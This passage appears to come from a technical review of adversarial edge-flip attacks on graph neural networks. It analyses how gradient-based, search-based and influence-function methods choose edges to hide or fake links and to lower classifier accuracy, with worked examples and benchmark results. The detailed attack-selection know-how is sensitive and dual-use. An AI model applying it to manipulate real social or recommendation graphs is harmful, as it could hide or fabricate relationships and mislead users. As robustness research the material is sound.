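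Deleting a random edge can have little effect even when the edge touches the target. In *Graph Poisoning for Node Rank Manipulation*, Hosseini, Hamidi Rad and colleagues deleted edges of a chosen node to push it down a search ranking. In a network of 7,650 Amazon photography products, each product has about 31 links on average. With one of their two ranking models, deleting one random edge lowered the target by 0.6 places on average, and deleting five lowered it by 0.7. When they chose the edges by trying out deletions and learning from the results, one deletion lowered the target by 5.7 places and five lowered it by 15.3.

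Some deletions had the opposite effect. On the PubMed citation network, with the other ranking model, deleting five random edges moved the target up 14 places. Hosseini and colleagues also used a variational graph auto-encoder to find the five edges that looked least likely to exist, and deleting those moved the target up 40 places. They suggest that some edges bring in noise, and that removing them gives the node a clearer vector. An attacker who wants to hide a link could waste some deletions in the same way, by removing edges to neighbours unrelated to the node at the other end. It is not clear whether Hosseini and colleagues retrained the ranking models after the deletions, and their experiment ranked nodes rather than predicting links between pairs.

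### Similar neighbours and node features

How much a neighbour matters also depends on how different it is from the others. If $\bar x$ is the plain average of $m$ vectors, then removing one of them, $x_k$, or adding a new one, $x_n$, moves the average by

$$\frac{\bar x-x_k}{m-1}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{x_n-\bar x}{m+1}$$

Adding or removing a neighbour close to the neighbourhood average barely changes a link's score. Many edges in a citation network lead to such neighbours, because papers on the same subject tend to cite one another and use similar words.

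Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, measure the strength of an added edge in much the same terms. Their "link noise" is

$$\mathrm{LN}(u,x)=\frac{\mathrm{DIS}(u,x)}{\sqrt{(d_u+2)(d_x+2)}}$$

where DIS measures how much the model's class predictions for $u$ and $x$ disagree. The denominator is the usual one after each degree has gone up by one. A new neighbour should therefore do most damage if it is unlike the target and has few other links.

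The test covered only node classification, with fixed model weights and added edges. For each target, the attacker could add as many edges as the target already had. The attack used link noise to shortlist five times as many edges as that limit, then calculated the actual effect of each. For a paper with four links in Cora, that is 20 candidates out of nearly 2,500. On a GCN the attack succeeded for 94% of targets, compared with 90% for NETTACK, an established attack that searches nearly all candidates. The comparison slightly favours the new attack, because its surrogate was also a GCN while NETTACK's was a simpler model. Still, the attacker could ignore more than 99% of the possible neighbours with very little loss of effectiveness.

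The new neighbours in these attacks had an average of 1.7 links in Cora, where the average paper has 4.1, and 1.2 in PubMed, where the average is 4.5. This is partly a result of the method, since the shortlist is chosen by link noise, which favours nodes with few links. Choosing edges by link noise alone worked for only 75% of the Cora targets, so it is a good filter but doesn't fully predict the damage.

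Fang and colleagues also tested how adding more edges affected one Cora paper. The best single edge lowered the model's probability for the correct class by 0.32, the best pair by 0.45 and the best three by 0.47, so the third edge added only 0.02. Each new neighbour has less weight because the paper already has more neighbours, but the probability may also have been close to zero by then, with little room to fall further.

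Flips at the same node can cancel out as well. Zhang and colleagues work out the expected change in a node's vector for features drawn from a known distribution. In the simplest case, the model adds up the neighbours' features once, without dividing by degrees. If an attacker flips the edges from $u$ to $a$ and to $b$, the expected squared change in $u$'s vector is

$$K_{aa}+K_{bb}+2\sigma_a\sigma_bK_{ab}$$

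$K_{ab}$ is the expected product of the features of $a$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ is $+1$ for an addition and $-1$ for a deletion. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are very similar, with $K_{aa} = K_{bb} = 1$ and $K_{ab} = 0.9$. Adding both gives $1 + 1 + 2(0.9) = 3.8$, but adding one and deleting the other gives $1 + 1 - 2(0.9) = 0.2$. Swapping a neighbour for a similar one therefore uses two edge flips but hardly changes the link's score.

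With one-hot input, two different nodes share no features, so this cancellation doesn't occur in the raw input. It can still occur in a GAE, because the trained starting vectors replace the features, and nodes with similar surroundings are likely to have similar vectors.

Real features also give each node information that no edge flip can remove. In a network where everyone has four neighbours, and ignoring ReLU, a node's own features make up 20% of the weight in its vector after two rounds. If the attacker cuts the node off completely, that share rises to 100%. Deleting edges therefore makes the model rely more on the node's own features, which may partly explain why many of Li and colleagues' attempts at dissolution failed.

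### The sign of the dot product

Suppose that a flip does change the score considerably. The prediction still stays the same unless the dot product changes sign. The dot product is

$$z_u\cdot z_v=\|z_u\|\,\|z_v\|\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two vectors. Making a vector shorter brings the dot product closer to zero but can't change its sign. If the dot product is 2 and the attacker halves the length of $u$'s vector, the score falls from 0.88 to 0.73, and if he removes nine-tenths of it, the score is still 0.55. The model goes on predicting the link. (A recommender that shows only the highest scores might drop it from the list much earlier.)

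Adding a neighbour whose vector is at right angles to $v$'s only shrinks the link's score towards zero, without making it negative. To hide the link, the attacker has to add neighbours whose vectors have a negative dot product with $v$'s, or delete edges to neighbours with a positive one until the score becomes negative.

The number of flips this takes grows with the neighbourhood. Treat $z_u$ as the plain average of $m$ contributions, each with a dot product of $D$ with $z_v$, and hold $z_v$ fixed. If the attacker adds $q$ neighbours whose dot products with $z_v$ are $-B$, the new value is

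$$\frac{mD-qB}{m+q}$$

which is negative only if $q>mD/B$. When $B=D$, he needs 5 new neighbours for a list of 4 and 41 for a list of 40. With fewer, he lowers the score but the prediction stays the same. Real contributions are unequal, so an attacker who first deletes the strongest ones can get by with fewer flips. A link whose dot product is already close to zero may need only one.

In node classification, too, an attack can worsen scores without changing more decisions. When Ma, Ding and Mei altered the features of 1% of the papers in the Citeseer network, the loss rose almost linearly with the size of the alteration, but accuracy soon stopped falling, because worsening the score of a paper that is already misclassified adds to the loss without adding an error. Their first method, which chose the nodes that random walks reach most often, lowered accuracy from 75.1% to 69.9%, only slightly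 below the 71.3% that resulted from choosing nodes at random. A corrected method that spread out the chosen nodes lowered accuracy to 65.1%, even though it raised the loss the least of all the methods they compared.

Zhang and colleagues saw something similar when they used GIN to classify molecules. Edge flips chosen to move the vectors moved them more than three times as far as random flips did, yet accuracy was 77% after the chosen flips and 71% after the random ones. Accuracy varied enough between trained copies that this order may be due to chance, but the larger movement didn't cause the larger loss of accuracy.

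### Whether the weight on real links protects them

The loss used to train a GAE multiplies the penalty for missing a real link by $w$, which is about 91 on Facebook. This weighting may make dissolution harder than activation, even if the attacker cannot affect training. The loss formula implies that direction, but no test has isolated the effect.

Suppose that, given everything the model can use, a pair has a probability $\pi$ of being linked. The score that makes the expected weighted loss smallest is

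$$P=\frac{w\pi}{w\pi+1-\pi}$$

This exceeds 0.5 when $\pi>1/(1+w)$. By the definition of $w$, that threshold equals the share of ones in the adjacency matrix, which is 1.1% on Facebook. A model that reached this ideal would predict a link for every pair more likely to be connected than a randomly drawn pair. To hide a friendship, an attacker would have to make it look less likely than one between two random users, while a fraudster would only have to make a false friendship look slightly more likely than that.

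The weight adds $\ln w$, or about 4.5, to every pair's dot product. A pair with an even chance of being linked therefore gets a dot product of 4.5 and a score of 0.99. Without the weight, its dot product would be zero, and the smallest change would decide the prediction. Training on equal numbers of links and sampled non-links has about the same effect as the weight.

The weight therefore makes every real link harder to hide, and every false one easier to create, than in an unweighted model. But hiding a link is not always harder than creating one. A pair with a 0.01% chance of being linked has a dot product of −4.7 even with the weight, about as far from the threshold as the even-chance pair. Which is harder depends on the targets' starting dot products, which Chen and colleagues do not report. A real GAE also has too few numbers per node to give every pair its ideal score.

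The higher success rates for activation in Li and colleagues' tests don't settle the question, because their flips also changed the training examples.

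## Where the gradient misjudges the effect of an edge change

An attacker who follows the gradient can use his budget on weak flips while stronger ones are available. Chen and colleagues rank edges by a gradient that is accurate for a tiny change to one edge while the rest of the graph stays the same. But a flip changes an entry in the adjacency matrix by 1, and an attacker usually makes several flips. If he attacks many links at once, he may also focus on the wrong ones because of how the loss is defined.

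### A flip is a change of one whole unit

In the seven-node example, deleting $ua$ and adding $ue$ have gradients of the same size, so IGA ranks them equally. But deleting $ua$ actually lowers the score more. It leaves one shared member in lists of 3 and 4, so the score falls from 0.125 to 1/12, or about 0.083. Adding $ue$ leaves two shared members in lists of 5 and 4, so the score falls only to 2/20, or 0.1.

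| Flip | Change predicted from the gradient | True change |
|---|---|---|
| delete $ua$ | −0.0313 | −0.0417 |
| add $ue$ | −0.0313 | −0.0250 |
| delete $uc$ | +0.0313 | +0.0417 |
| add $ud$ | +0.0313 | +0.0250 |

The last two rows are flips that IGA skips when it wants to hide the link, because they would raise the score.

As an edge fades out, $u$'s list gets shorter and each remaining member counts for more, so the effect grows along the way. As a new edge comes in, the list gets longer and the effect weakens. If the list has $m$ members, the true change is the predicted one multiplied by

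$$\frac{m}{m-1}\ \text{ for a deletion},\qquad \frac{m}{m+1}\ \text{ for an addition}$$

For a Cora paper with four links, $m$ is 5, and the gradient underestimates the effect of a deletion by 20% and overestimates the effect of an addition by 20%. For a Facebook user with 44 friends, both errors are about 2%. In this simple model, the error matters mainly in sparse networks.

The gradient's error can be large enough to make the attacker choose the wrong edge. Suppose $u$ has three friends and $v$ has seven, including all three of $u$'s. Adding an outsider to $u$'s friends has the largest usable gradient, 0.0234, and actually lowers the score by 0.0188. Deleting the edge between $v$ and a shared friend has a smaller gradient, 0.0195, but lowers the score by 0.0223. IGA would add the outsider, which lowers the score by about a sixth less than the deletion would.

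The error shrinks quickly as the step gets smaller. If the attacker could lower the entry for $ua$ from 1 to 0.9, the prediction would be only 3% off. The attack on link weights by Pu and colleagues should therefore be less affected by this problem than IGA, provided its steps are small.

In the plain-average example, the gradient at least has the right sign, because the correction factors are positive. The ReLU in a GAE removes that guarantee, and an edge with a gradient of zero can still affect a link's score. Suppose one number in a node's first-round vector is −0.2 before ReLU sets it to zero. Strengthening an edge very slightly leaves it at zero, so this number adds nothing to the gradient. A whole new edge that contributes 0.5 would bring it to 0.3, and it would then affect the score.

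Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, use Taylor's theorem to explain why the gradient can misjudge a flip. The loss after a flip equals the old loss plus a gradient term and a remainder. The remainder is negligible only for small steps, and a flip always changes an entry by a full 1. They illustrate this with two entries, both 0 at the start, and a gradient of (1, 0). The function $x-x^2+y^2$, for example, has this gradient at the starting point. An attacker trying to raise its value would follow the gradient and set $x$ to 1, which leaves the value at 0, while setting $y$ to 1 would have raised it to 1.

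Such cases are easy to find in trained models. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) looked for them in a two-round GNN that classifies the papers in Cora-ML, a citation network related to Cora. For every paper, it found several flips that moved the loss in the opposite direction to the one the gradient predicted. The study does not report what share of all flips behaves this way, so it is hard to tell how often an attacker would choose one.

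#### Trying the flip instead

One remedy is to make each candidate flip, recompute the loss and keep the best flip. Zhang, Dong and colleagues do this in G-FairAttack, which tries to make a classifier treat two groups of people more unequally. On a Facebook network of 1,045 users, they compared it with Zügner and Günnemann's attack, which chooses flips by meta-gradient, giving both attacks the same graph and surrogate at each step. The gap in treatment between the groups grew in 28 steps of G-FairAttack and shrank in one. With the meta-gradient attack, it grew in five steps and shrank in five.

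Treating an edge flip as a tiny change may explain only part of the gradient's poor result. The gap depends on yes-or-no predictions, which have no useful derivative, so the gradient attack had to use predicted probabilities instead. An attack on a single link does not have this difficulty.

The closest evidence for a single target is Dai and colleagues' comparison on Cora, where the gradient did almost as well as exhaustive search. But that test covered only deletions, and in the toy example the gradient overstates the effect of additions.

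### Flips that change one another's effects

The gradient describes one change at a time, so the attacker can't find the joint effect of several flips by adding up their gradients. In the seven-node example, the sum can be far too high or far too low.

| Two flips | Sum of their separate true effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| delete $ua$ and $ub$ | −0.083 | −0.125 |
| delete $ua$ and $va$ | −0.083 | −0.014 |
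| add $ue$ and $ve$ | −0.050 | −0.005 |

Either addition alone brings in an outsider who dilutes a list. Together they make $e$ a shared friend, which cancels most of the dilution.

Once the attacker has deleted both $ua$ and $ub$, the score is zero and adding $ue$ does nothing, but $ue$ is still tied for first place in the original ranking. An attacker who recomputes the gradient, as IGA does, gets zero for $ue$ and can skip that flip.

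Recomputing also matters because an added edge can bring other edges close enough to the target to affect it. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) describes an attack on node classification that saves memory by using only the subgraph near the target. After each flip, the attack computes new gradients. If a new edge has brought a node close enough to the target, the attack also adds that node's edges to the subgraph, which it would miss if it kept using the original one.

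A recomputed gradient still measures only the effect of tiny changes, and it can't reverse a poor first flip. Suppose IGA breaks the tie in the example by adding $ue$. The score falls to 0.1, and the next gradient correctly ranks deleting $ua$ or $ub$ highest. After this second flip the score is 0.0625, whereas two deletions would have brought it to zero.

Recomputing also doesn't reveal flips that work only as a pair. If $u$ and $v$ have three friends each and share just one, the score is 0.0625. Adding $ue$ or $ve$ alone lowers it to 0.05, but adding both raises it to 0.08. Someone trying to create a false link would reject both flips if he judged them one by one. He wouldn't lose much here, because linking $u$ to one of $v$'s other friends raises the score to 0.1 with a single flip. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also found such reversals for every paper they examined, although they searched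 specifically among pairs of flips at the same node.

An attacker can look further ahead by trying several flips in each round instead of one. *Time-aware Gradient Attack on Dynamic Network Link Prediction* (2019) does this for networks that change over time, where the model predicts a link from past snapshots. In each round, the attacker tries each of several flips with large gradients and recomputes the gradients for each resulting network. At the end, the attacker picks the altered network in which the model gives the target link the lowest probability. With two snapshots, two candidates and eight rounds, there are $2^{15}$, or 32,768, possible altered networks. Because the final choice uses the model's actual output, it corrects some of the gradient's errors, but only among flips that the gradient ranked near the top.

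### Sampling the gradient along the way

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, reduce the error by measuring the gradient at several points between "no edge" and "edge". Their attack, AtkSE, first uses the ordinary gradient to shortlist 64 flips. For each flip, it sets the adjacency matrix entry to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 in turn and averages the gradients at those values.

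On the toy graph, this gives 0.0393 for deleting $ua$ and 0.0239 for adding $ue$. The true values are 0.0417 and 0.0250, so five samples are enough to break the tie correctly. But the method seems more complicated than necessary. AtkSE doesn't retrain the surrogate between samples, and with fixed weights the exact average gradient over the whole interval is the loss with the edge minus the loss without it. The attacker could get this difference by evaluating the loss once for each candidate, as G-FairAttack does.

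AtkSE also deals with randomness in the surrogate. Liu and colleagues retrained a surrogate 500 times from different starting weights and tracked the gradients of two edges. The gradients averaged about 0.007 and 0.004, and flipping the first edge did more damage, but the two ranges overlapped, so an attacker who trained one surrogate could rank the edges in the wrong order. Averaging over many surrogates would take a lot of computation, so AtkSE adds 0.8 times the accumulated gradient from earlier rounds to each new gradient. It also averages gradients over five copies of the graph with slightly altered node features.

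Reusing old gradients can cause errors when flips interact. In the toy graph, the gradient for $va$ turns negative after the attacker deletes $ua$, but adding 0.8 times the old value makes it positive again, at 0.004, so the attacker might delete $va$ by mistake. This is probably a minor problem in an attack on a whole network and a larger one for IGA, whose flips cluster around one pair.

Liu and colleagues tested AtkSE as a poisoning attack on node classifiers, with a budget of 5% of the edges. They compared it with Meta-Self, the version of Zügner and Günnemann's attack that uses the surrogate's predictions in place of the labels the attacker lacks. With a GCN as the victim, Meta-Self lowered accuracy on Cora from 81.7% to 75.8%, and AtkSE lowered it to 73.7%. On a network of political blogs, accuracy was 75.8% after Meta-Self and 71.5% after AtkSE. AtkSE lowered accuracy more than Meta-Self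 in seven of eight tests, and by about 1.3 points more on average across all eight.

Only part of this gain comes from the finer gradient. The victim's accuracy rose by an average of 0.8 points when Liu and colleagues removed the sampling step, and by 0.9 points when they removed the accumulated gradient. Treating a flip as a tiny change therefore causes some error in these tests, but the effect is small compared with the 8 to 24 points by which the full attack lowered the GCN's accuracy.

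### Budget spent on links the model already misses

An untargeted attack sums the loss over many links, so the attacker must divide the flips among them. Cross-entropy can waste flips on links the model already misses. For a real link with dot product $x$ and score $P$, the loss before weighting is $-\ln P$, and its slope in $x$ has magnitude $1-P$. This is 0.88 for a link the model already misses, with $x=-2$, and 0.0067 for one it predicts confidently, with $x=5$, so the missed link counts 132 times as much in the structural gradient.

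This factor doesn't change IGA's ranking when there is a single target, but with many targets, each target link has its own factor, and edges near missed links rank higher.

Liu, Luo and colleagues describe this problem for node classification in *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* (2023). Let $P$ be the probability the model gives a node's correct class. The derivative of $\ln P$ is $1/P$, so a node with $P = 0.1$ gets four times the weight of a node with $P = 0.4$. Each edge flip against a misclassified node lowers its $P$ further and increases its weight in the next round. Their remedy, GraD, multiplies the loss by $P$ and treats that factor as a constant during differentiation, which amounts to lowering $P$ instead of $\ln P$.

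The same change would give a real link the slope $P(1-P)$.

| Dot product of a real link | Prediction | Slope with cross-entropy | Slope with GraD's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | missed by a wide margin | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| −2 | missed | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 0.1 | barely found | 0.475 | 0.249 |
| 5 | found by a wide margin | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Suppose one flip would lower the second link's dot product by 0.1, and another would lower the third link's by 0.15. With cross-entropy, the attacker would choose the first flip, which changes no prediction. With GraD's loss, the attacker would choose the second flip, and the model would then miss another link.

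In Liu and colleagues' tests, this simple change lowered accuracy more than AtkSE's refinements did. With a GCN as victim and a 5% budget, GraD lowered accuracy by an average of 4.1 points more than Meta-Self across four networks, while AtkSE lowered it by 2.4 points more than Meta-Self. The two papers report identical figures for Meta-Self, so the comparison is probably fair. GraD's advantage was largest on political blogs and smallest on Cora-ML, where AtkSE did better.

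How much of this applies to link prediction depends on the measure of damage. If the measure is the number of real links that score below 0.5, the argument is the same as for classification. But the AUC depends on the order of the scores. Lowering a missed link's dot product from −2 to −3 reduces the AUC if some non-links have dot products between those values, so flips near missed links may still do harm. The effect on the AUC depends on how many non-links score close to the attacked link, which neither loss measures.

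The weight $w$ adds a complication that node classification doesn't have. It is the same for all real links, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them. But if the attack loss also covers non-links, a weight of 91 on Facebook would direct nearly all of the budget towards hiding real links. The AUC gives links and non-links equal importance, so an attacker who wanted to lower it would do better to drop the weight.

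### Guidance from the original graph

Meta-Self and GraD need a label for every node they try to get misclassified. The attacker knows only a few true labels and fills in the rest with predictions from a surrogate trained on the original graph. *Surrogate as Teacher* (Peng and Xu, 2026) argues that these predictions go out of date as the attacker alters the graph, and that assigning each node a single class hides the surrogate's uncertainty.

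Their attack, MetaDist, uses two surrogates. In each round, it trains the "student" from scratch on the current altered graph. The "teacher" starts with weights from the original graph and takes one small training step per round, using the student's last gradient. MetaDist then looks for the flip that makes their predictions differ most. If $q_c$ and $p_c$ are the probabilities that student and teacher give to class $c$, it tries to increase

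$$\sum_c q_c\ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

for the unlabelled nodes. This is the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence. Its slope is close to zero when the student agrees with the teacher and also when it confidently disagrees, so the attack concentrates on undecided nodes, as GraD does.

Peng and Xu reran the earlier attacks with the same 5% budget. The table gives the accuracy of a GCN trained on each altered graph.

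| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Political blogs | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 72.1% | 95.2% | 85.6% |
| Meta-Self | 75.2% | 68.3% | 77.6% | 80.6% |
| AtkSE | 77.2% | 65.2% | 76.0% | 75.4% |
| GraD | 69.5% | 60.5% | 74.4% | 79.9% |
| MetaDist | 67.2% | 57.6% | 68.1% | 73.8% |

GraD again beat Meta-Self on every network, but AtkSE did not. On Cora, AtkSE was two points weaker than Meta-Self, so the benefit of its finer gradients is less certain than it seemed from the original tests.

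MetaDist was the most effective attack throughout, and where its loss directs the budget contributed more to this than its adapting teacher. With a fixed teacher, accuracy under attack was 1.1 to 4.4 points higher, though on Cora the difference is within the variation between training runs. When Peng and Xu replaced the reverse divergence with the ordinary one, whose slope is largest for nodes that are already misclassified and which therefore directs more of the budget to them, accuracy rose by 5 to 10 points.

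Peng and Xu also say the reverse divergence gives stronger gradients than GraD, over ten times as large for undecided nodes. Multiplying a loss by ten leaves the ranking of edges unchanged, so the reverse divergence's advantage must come from how it weights nodes relative to one another.

It is also unclear why old labels should become stale, since a paper's subject doesn't change when someone adds a false citation. Peng and Xu suggest that the adapting teacher also helps because an attack against a series of slightly different models is less likely to exploit the quirks of any one of them.

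An attacker using IGA doesn't need such guidance, because he knows whether his target link exists. The problem could arise in an untargeted attack on links missing from the attacker's data, if he used a surrogate's predictions to guess which of those links exist. MetaDist has not been adapted to that case, and its two-model design would need a new loss for pairs of nodes.

### Searching without a gradient

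EvA, by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, uses a genetic algorithm instead of the gradient. It starts with many random sets of edge flips, each as large as the budget allows. It tries each set on the model, keeps those that lower accuracy most, combines parts of them into new sets and replaces some flips at random. Each replacement adds or removes an edge at a node under attack that the model still classifies correctly, so none is too far from such a node to affect it.

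The main tests compared EvA with PRBCD, a leading gradient attack that saves memory by working on random blocks of the adjacency matrix. Both were used as evasion attacks on node classifiers that had not seen the test nodes during training. With a budget of 5% of the edges at the attacked nodes, PRBCD lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML to 66.5%, and EvA lowered it to 53.0%.

The absence of a gradient explains only part of that gap. A basic genetic algorithm, much like the one Dai and colleagues used in 2018, left accuracy at 78.9% when it scored flips by cross-entropy, making it a much weaker attack than PRBCD. Scoring flips by accuracy instead lowered this to 54.0%, nearly matching EvA. But PRBCD already uses a loss designed to avoid wasting flips on misclassified nodes, and EvA remained well ahead even with a loss of that kind. Akhondzadeh and colleagues suspect that PRBCD gets stuck with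 sets of flips that no small change improves. Giving PRBCD more memory or more steps hardly helped, while EvA kept improving with a larger population.

The advantage may be smaller for a GAE, which normally predicts on the same graph it trained on. In a test on Cora-ML that also used the same graph for training and prediction, EvA and two other attacks were within 1.4 points of one another at a budget of 20%.

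Akhondzadeh and colleagues also attacked single nodes, which is closer to what IGA does. Accuracy can't guide the search here, because it is the same for every set of flips that fails, so EvA used a loss that measures how close the node is to being misclassified. PRBCD did better when one flip was allowed, and EvA did better with two or more. With up to ten flips per node on Cora-ML, PRBCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA on 2. These results are consistent with the gradient usually being a good guide to the first flip but a worse one to combinations.

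For a link, the dot product could replace that loss. Limiting the search to pairs that include one end of the target would cut the number of candidate pairs on the Facebook network from 8 million to about 8,000. Akhondzadeh and colleagues did not test link prediction, so it is unknown how many of the links that IGA failed to hide could have been hidden by a search like this with the same budget.

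## How retraining cancels or magnifies an edge change

An edge flip can have a very different effect once the victim trains on the altered graph. In link prediction, an edge carries information between nodes, as it does in node classification, but it is also an example of a true link that the model has to learn to reproduce. A single flip therefore changes both the information passed between nodes and the training examples, and these two changes can push a link's score in the same direction or in opposite directions.

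### An edge as a path and as an example

During training, the weighted loss of the graph auto-encoder (GAE) pulls the dot product of a linked pair up with a strength of $w(1-P)$. It pushes the dot product of an unlinked pair down with a strength of $P$. Flipping a pair therefore changes the pull on it by

$$w(1-P)+P$$

On the Facebook network, $w$ is about 91.4. Deleting a friendship that the model already scores at 0.99 changes the pull by 1.9. Adding a false friendship between two users with a score of 0.1 changes it by 82, 43 times as much. As training examples, unlikely additions therefore disturb training far more than deletions of links the model fits well.

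The seven-node example shows how this affects the score of a different pair. In that example, $u$ and $v$ share the friends $a$ and $b$. Node $c$ is a friend of $u$ but not $v$, $d$ is a friend of $v$ but not $u$, and $e$ is a friend of $d$.

| Flip | Effect on the score of $uv$ as a path | Likely effect as a training example |
|---|---|---|
| delete $ua$ | lowers it, because $u$ and $v$ share one friend fewer | lowers it, because training no longer pulls $u$ towards $a$, who is still linked to $v$ |
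| add $ud$ | raises it, because $d$ becomes a shared friend | raises it, because training pulls $u$ towards $d$ and so towards $v$ |
| delete $uc$ | raises it, because $c$ no longer dilutes $u$'s vector | raises it, because training no longer pulls $u$ towards $c$ |
| add $ue$ | lowers it, because $e$ dilutes $u$'s vector | may raise it, because training makes $u$ and $e$ more alike |

The roles conflict when the attacker adds the outsider $e$. Dilution works because $e$'s vector has little in common with $v$'s. But training now treats $ue$ as a true link, and it can satisfy this by moving $u$ towards $e$ or $e$ towards $u$. Since $e$ has only one other edge, it is probably easier to move, and it then dilutes $u$'s vector less. With fixed weights, Fang and colleagues found that new neighbours with few links tend to do the most damage. For a link predictor that retrains, such neighbours may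 be a worse choice. (The directions in the right-hand column follow from the loss, not from an experiment.)

### What retraining can compensate for

Retraining can undo a change that affects many links in the same way, but it can do little about a change to one link. Suppose a model predicts a value of $\theta f$ for each link, where $f$ is the evidence for that link and $\theta$ is a weight shared by all of them. There are ten training links, each with $f=1$ and a correct value of 1, and training minimises the squared error. If an attacker halves the evidence for all ten, retraining doubles $\theta$ and every prediction is again 1. If he halves it for only one, the new weight is

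$$\theta=\frac{9+0.5}{9+0.25}\approx1.03$$

and the prediction for that link is 0.51. Retraining has recovered about 3% of the damage.

In a GAE with one-hot input, retraining also changes each node's starting vector, which can make deletions more harmful than under fixed weights. If an attacker deletes all of $u$'s edges, every training example that includes $u$ is now a non-link, so training pushes down $u$'s scores with all other nodes, including $v$. A model with word features is less vulnerable because it can still use the words of an isolated paper.

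### Estimating the result without retraining

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if its training data were slightly different. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks*, derive one for edge flips in node classification. If $f$ is any quantity of interest, such as the loss on a validation set, flipping the pair $ij$ changes it by approximately

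$$\Delta f\approx-\frac1N\,\nabla_\theta f^{\top}C^{-1}\sum_k\Big(\nabla_\theta L_k(A')-\nabla_\theta L_k(A)\Big)\;+\;q\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{ij}}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{ji}}\right)$$

The term before the plus sign is the effect through changed weights. $L_k$ is the loss on training node $k$, and $N$ is the number of training nodes. The difference in brackets is the change in the training gradient when the flip turns $A$ into $A'$ and the weights stay fixed. The matrix $C$ describes how sharply the training loss curves as the weights move, with a small constant added to its diagonal to make it invertible. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ turns the change in gradient into an estimated shift of the weights, and $\nabla_\theta f$ turns that shift into a change in $f$.

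The rest of the formula is the effect through changed message paths, with $q=1$ for an addition and $q=-1$ for a deletion. IGA uses only this part, the structural gradient. Like the influence function, a meta-gradient covers both effects, but the attacker has to differentiate through the training steps to compute it, whereas the influence function can be computed from the finished model alone.

The two effects can nearly cancel. The earlier one-weight model predicts $a\theta$ for a link whose correct value is 1. With an edge strength of $a=1$, training ends at $\theta=1$. If the attacker lowers $a$ to 0.9, the formula gives −0.1 through the message path and +0.09 through the weight, for a total of −0.01. The true change after retraining is zero, because $\theta$ rises until the prediction is 1 again. If the attacker lowers $a$ to 0.5, the formula gives −0.5 and +0.25, although the true change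 is still zero. The formula therefore captures 90% of the compensation for the smaller change but only half of it for the larger one.

#### How well the estimates match

Heo and colleagues compared the predicted and measured effects of edge changes on several kinds of GNN. For a graph convolutional network (GCN) with four rounds of averaging, the correlation between the two reached 0.95 on Cora. It stayed above 0.8 on the other networks and models, and was 0.84 when they added 100 edges to Cora at once. The effects through weights and through message paths were similar in size but only weakly correlated. An attacker who ranks flips by the structural gradient alone would therefore miss the effect through weights, which is about as large as the effect the gradient captures.

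These correlations don't show that the formula can predict the result of training a new model. To measure the "actual" effect, Heo and colleagues fine-tuned the trained weights with an objective that penalises large changes to the weights and outputs. They had a good reason, because in models like these the random starting weights can affect the result of retraining more than the change in the data does. But when a victim trains from scratch, the random starting weights can affect that result in the same way.

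An earlier estimate, by Chen and colleagues in 2022 (a different group from the one behind IGA), avoids this problem by using a simpler model, simple graph convolution (SGC), which is a GCN without ReLU. Its training loss is convex and has a single lowest point, so retraining leads to the same weights whatever the starting point. Their formula covers only deletions and includes only the effect through the weights. When they retrained the model after removing an edge or node, the rank correlations between the predicted and actual changes in loss were between 0.85 and 0.98.

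Heo and colleagues criticise this method for leaving out the message paths. When they applied it to their four-layer GCN, its correlations were only 0.09 and 0.14 for two measures of how information spreads through the network. But the comparison was uneven, because they tested the older method against retraining on the altered graph and their own against fine-tuning, which is probably easier to predict.

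The 2022 results also help explain why many flips do little harm. Chen and colleagues found that influence roughly follows a power law, with a small share of the edges accounting for most of it. On Citeseer, deleting edges between well-connected papers generally had less effect than deleting other edges. Dilution therefore seems to weaken such edges after retraining as well as under fixed weights, at least in this simple model.

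#### What link prediction would add

Both influence functions assume that the labels stay the same when an edge changes. In link prediction, the flip also changes one of the correct answers. If $Y$ is the table of correct answers before the flip and $Y'$ is the table after it, the change in the training gradient splits into

$$\big[\nabla_\theta L(A',Y)-\nabla_\theta L(A,Y)\big]+\big[\nabla_\theta L(A',Y')-\nabla_\theta L(A',Y)\big]$$

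The left bracket is the edge's effect as a message-passing path, and the right bracket is its effect as a training example. Neither group tested its method on link prediction, so the sizes of these effects in a real GAE are unknown.

Heo and colleagues used their estimates to attack node classifiers. On PubMed, flips amounting to 5% of the edges lowered accuracy from 75.6% to 69.9%, compared with 70.9% for the gradient attack PRBCD and 73.5% for DICE. On Cora, their attack lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 78.4%, compared with 78.7% for PRBCD. These leads over PRBCD are no larger than the variation between runs, so the benefit of including the weights is hard to see in these results.

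### When the surrogate differs from the victim

Every term in the influence formula depends on the model the attacker uses to compute it. If the surrogate model averages neighbours twice and the victim model four times, the surrogate gives a gradient of zero to edges three hops away that affect the victim. It will also overestimate the effect of some nearby edges, because the victim mixes their effect with information from a larger neighbourhood.

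In *Revisiting Edge Perturbation for Graph Neural Network in Graph Data Augmentation and Attack*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared two-layer and eight-layer node classifiers under the same attacks. Deep GCNs usually classify less accurately than shallow ones, but under attack the deep model was more accurate in almost half of the cases, most clearly with Zügner and Günnemann's meta-gradient attack. Some edge flips that work on a shallow model therefore lose part of their effect on a deeper one.

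Edge flips chosen on a surrogate model transfer better to the victim model when both average neighbours in the same way. Chen and colleagues chose deletions using SGC as the surrogate, then trained a GCN as the victim on the altered graph. Deleting 5% of the edges lowered accuracy from 81.1% to 72.8% on Cora and from 79.8% to 64.1% on PubMed. With DICE restricted to deletions, accuracy was 80.0% on Cora and 79.1% on PubMed.

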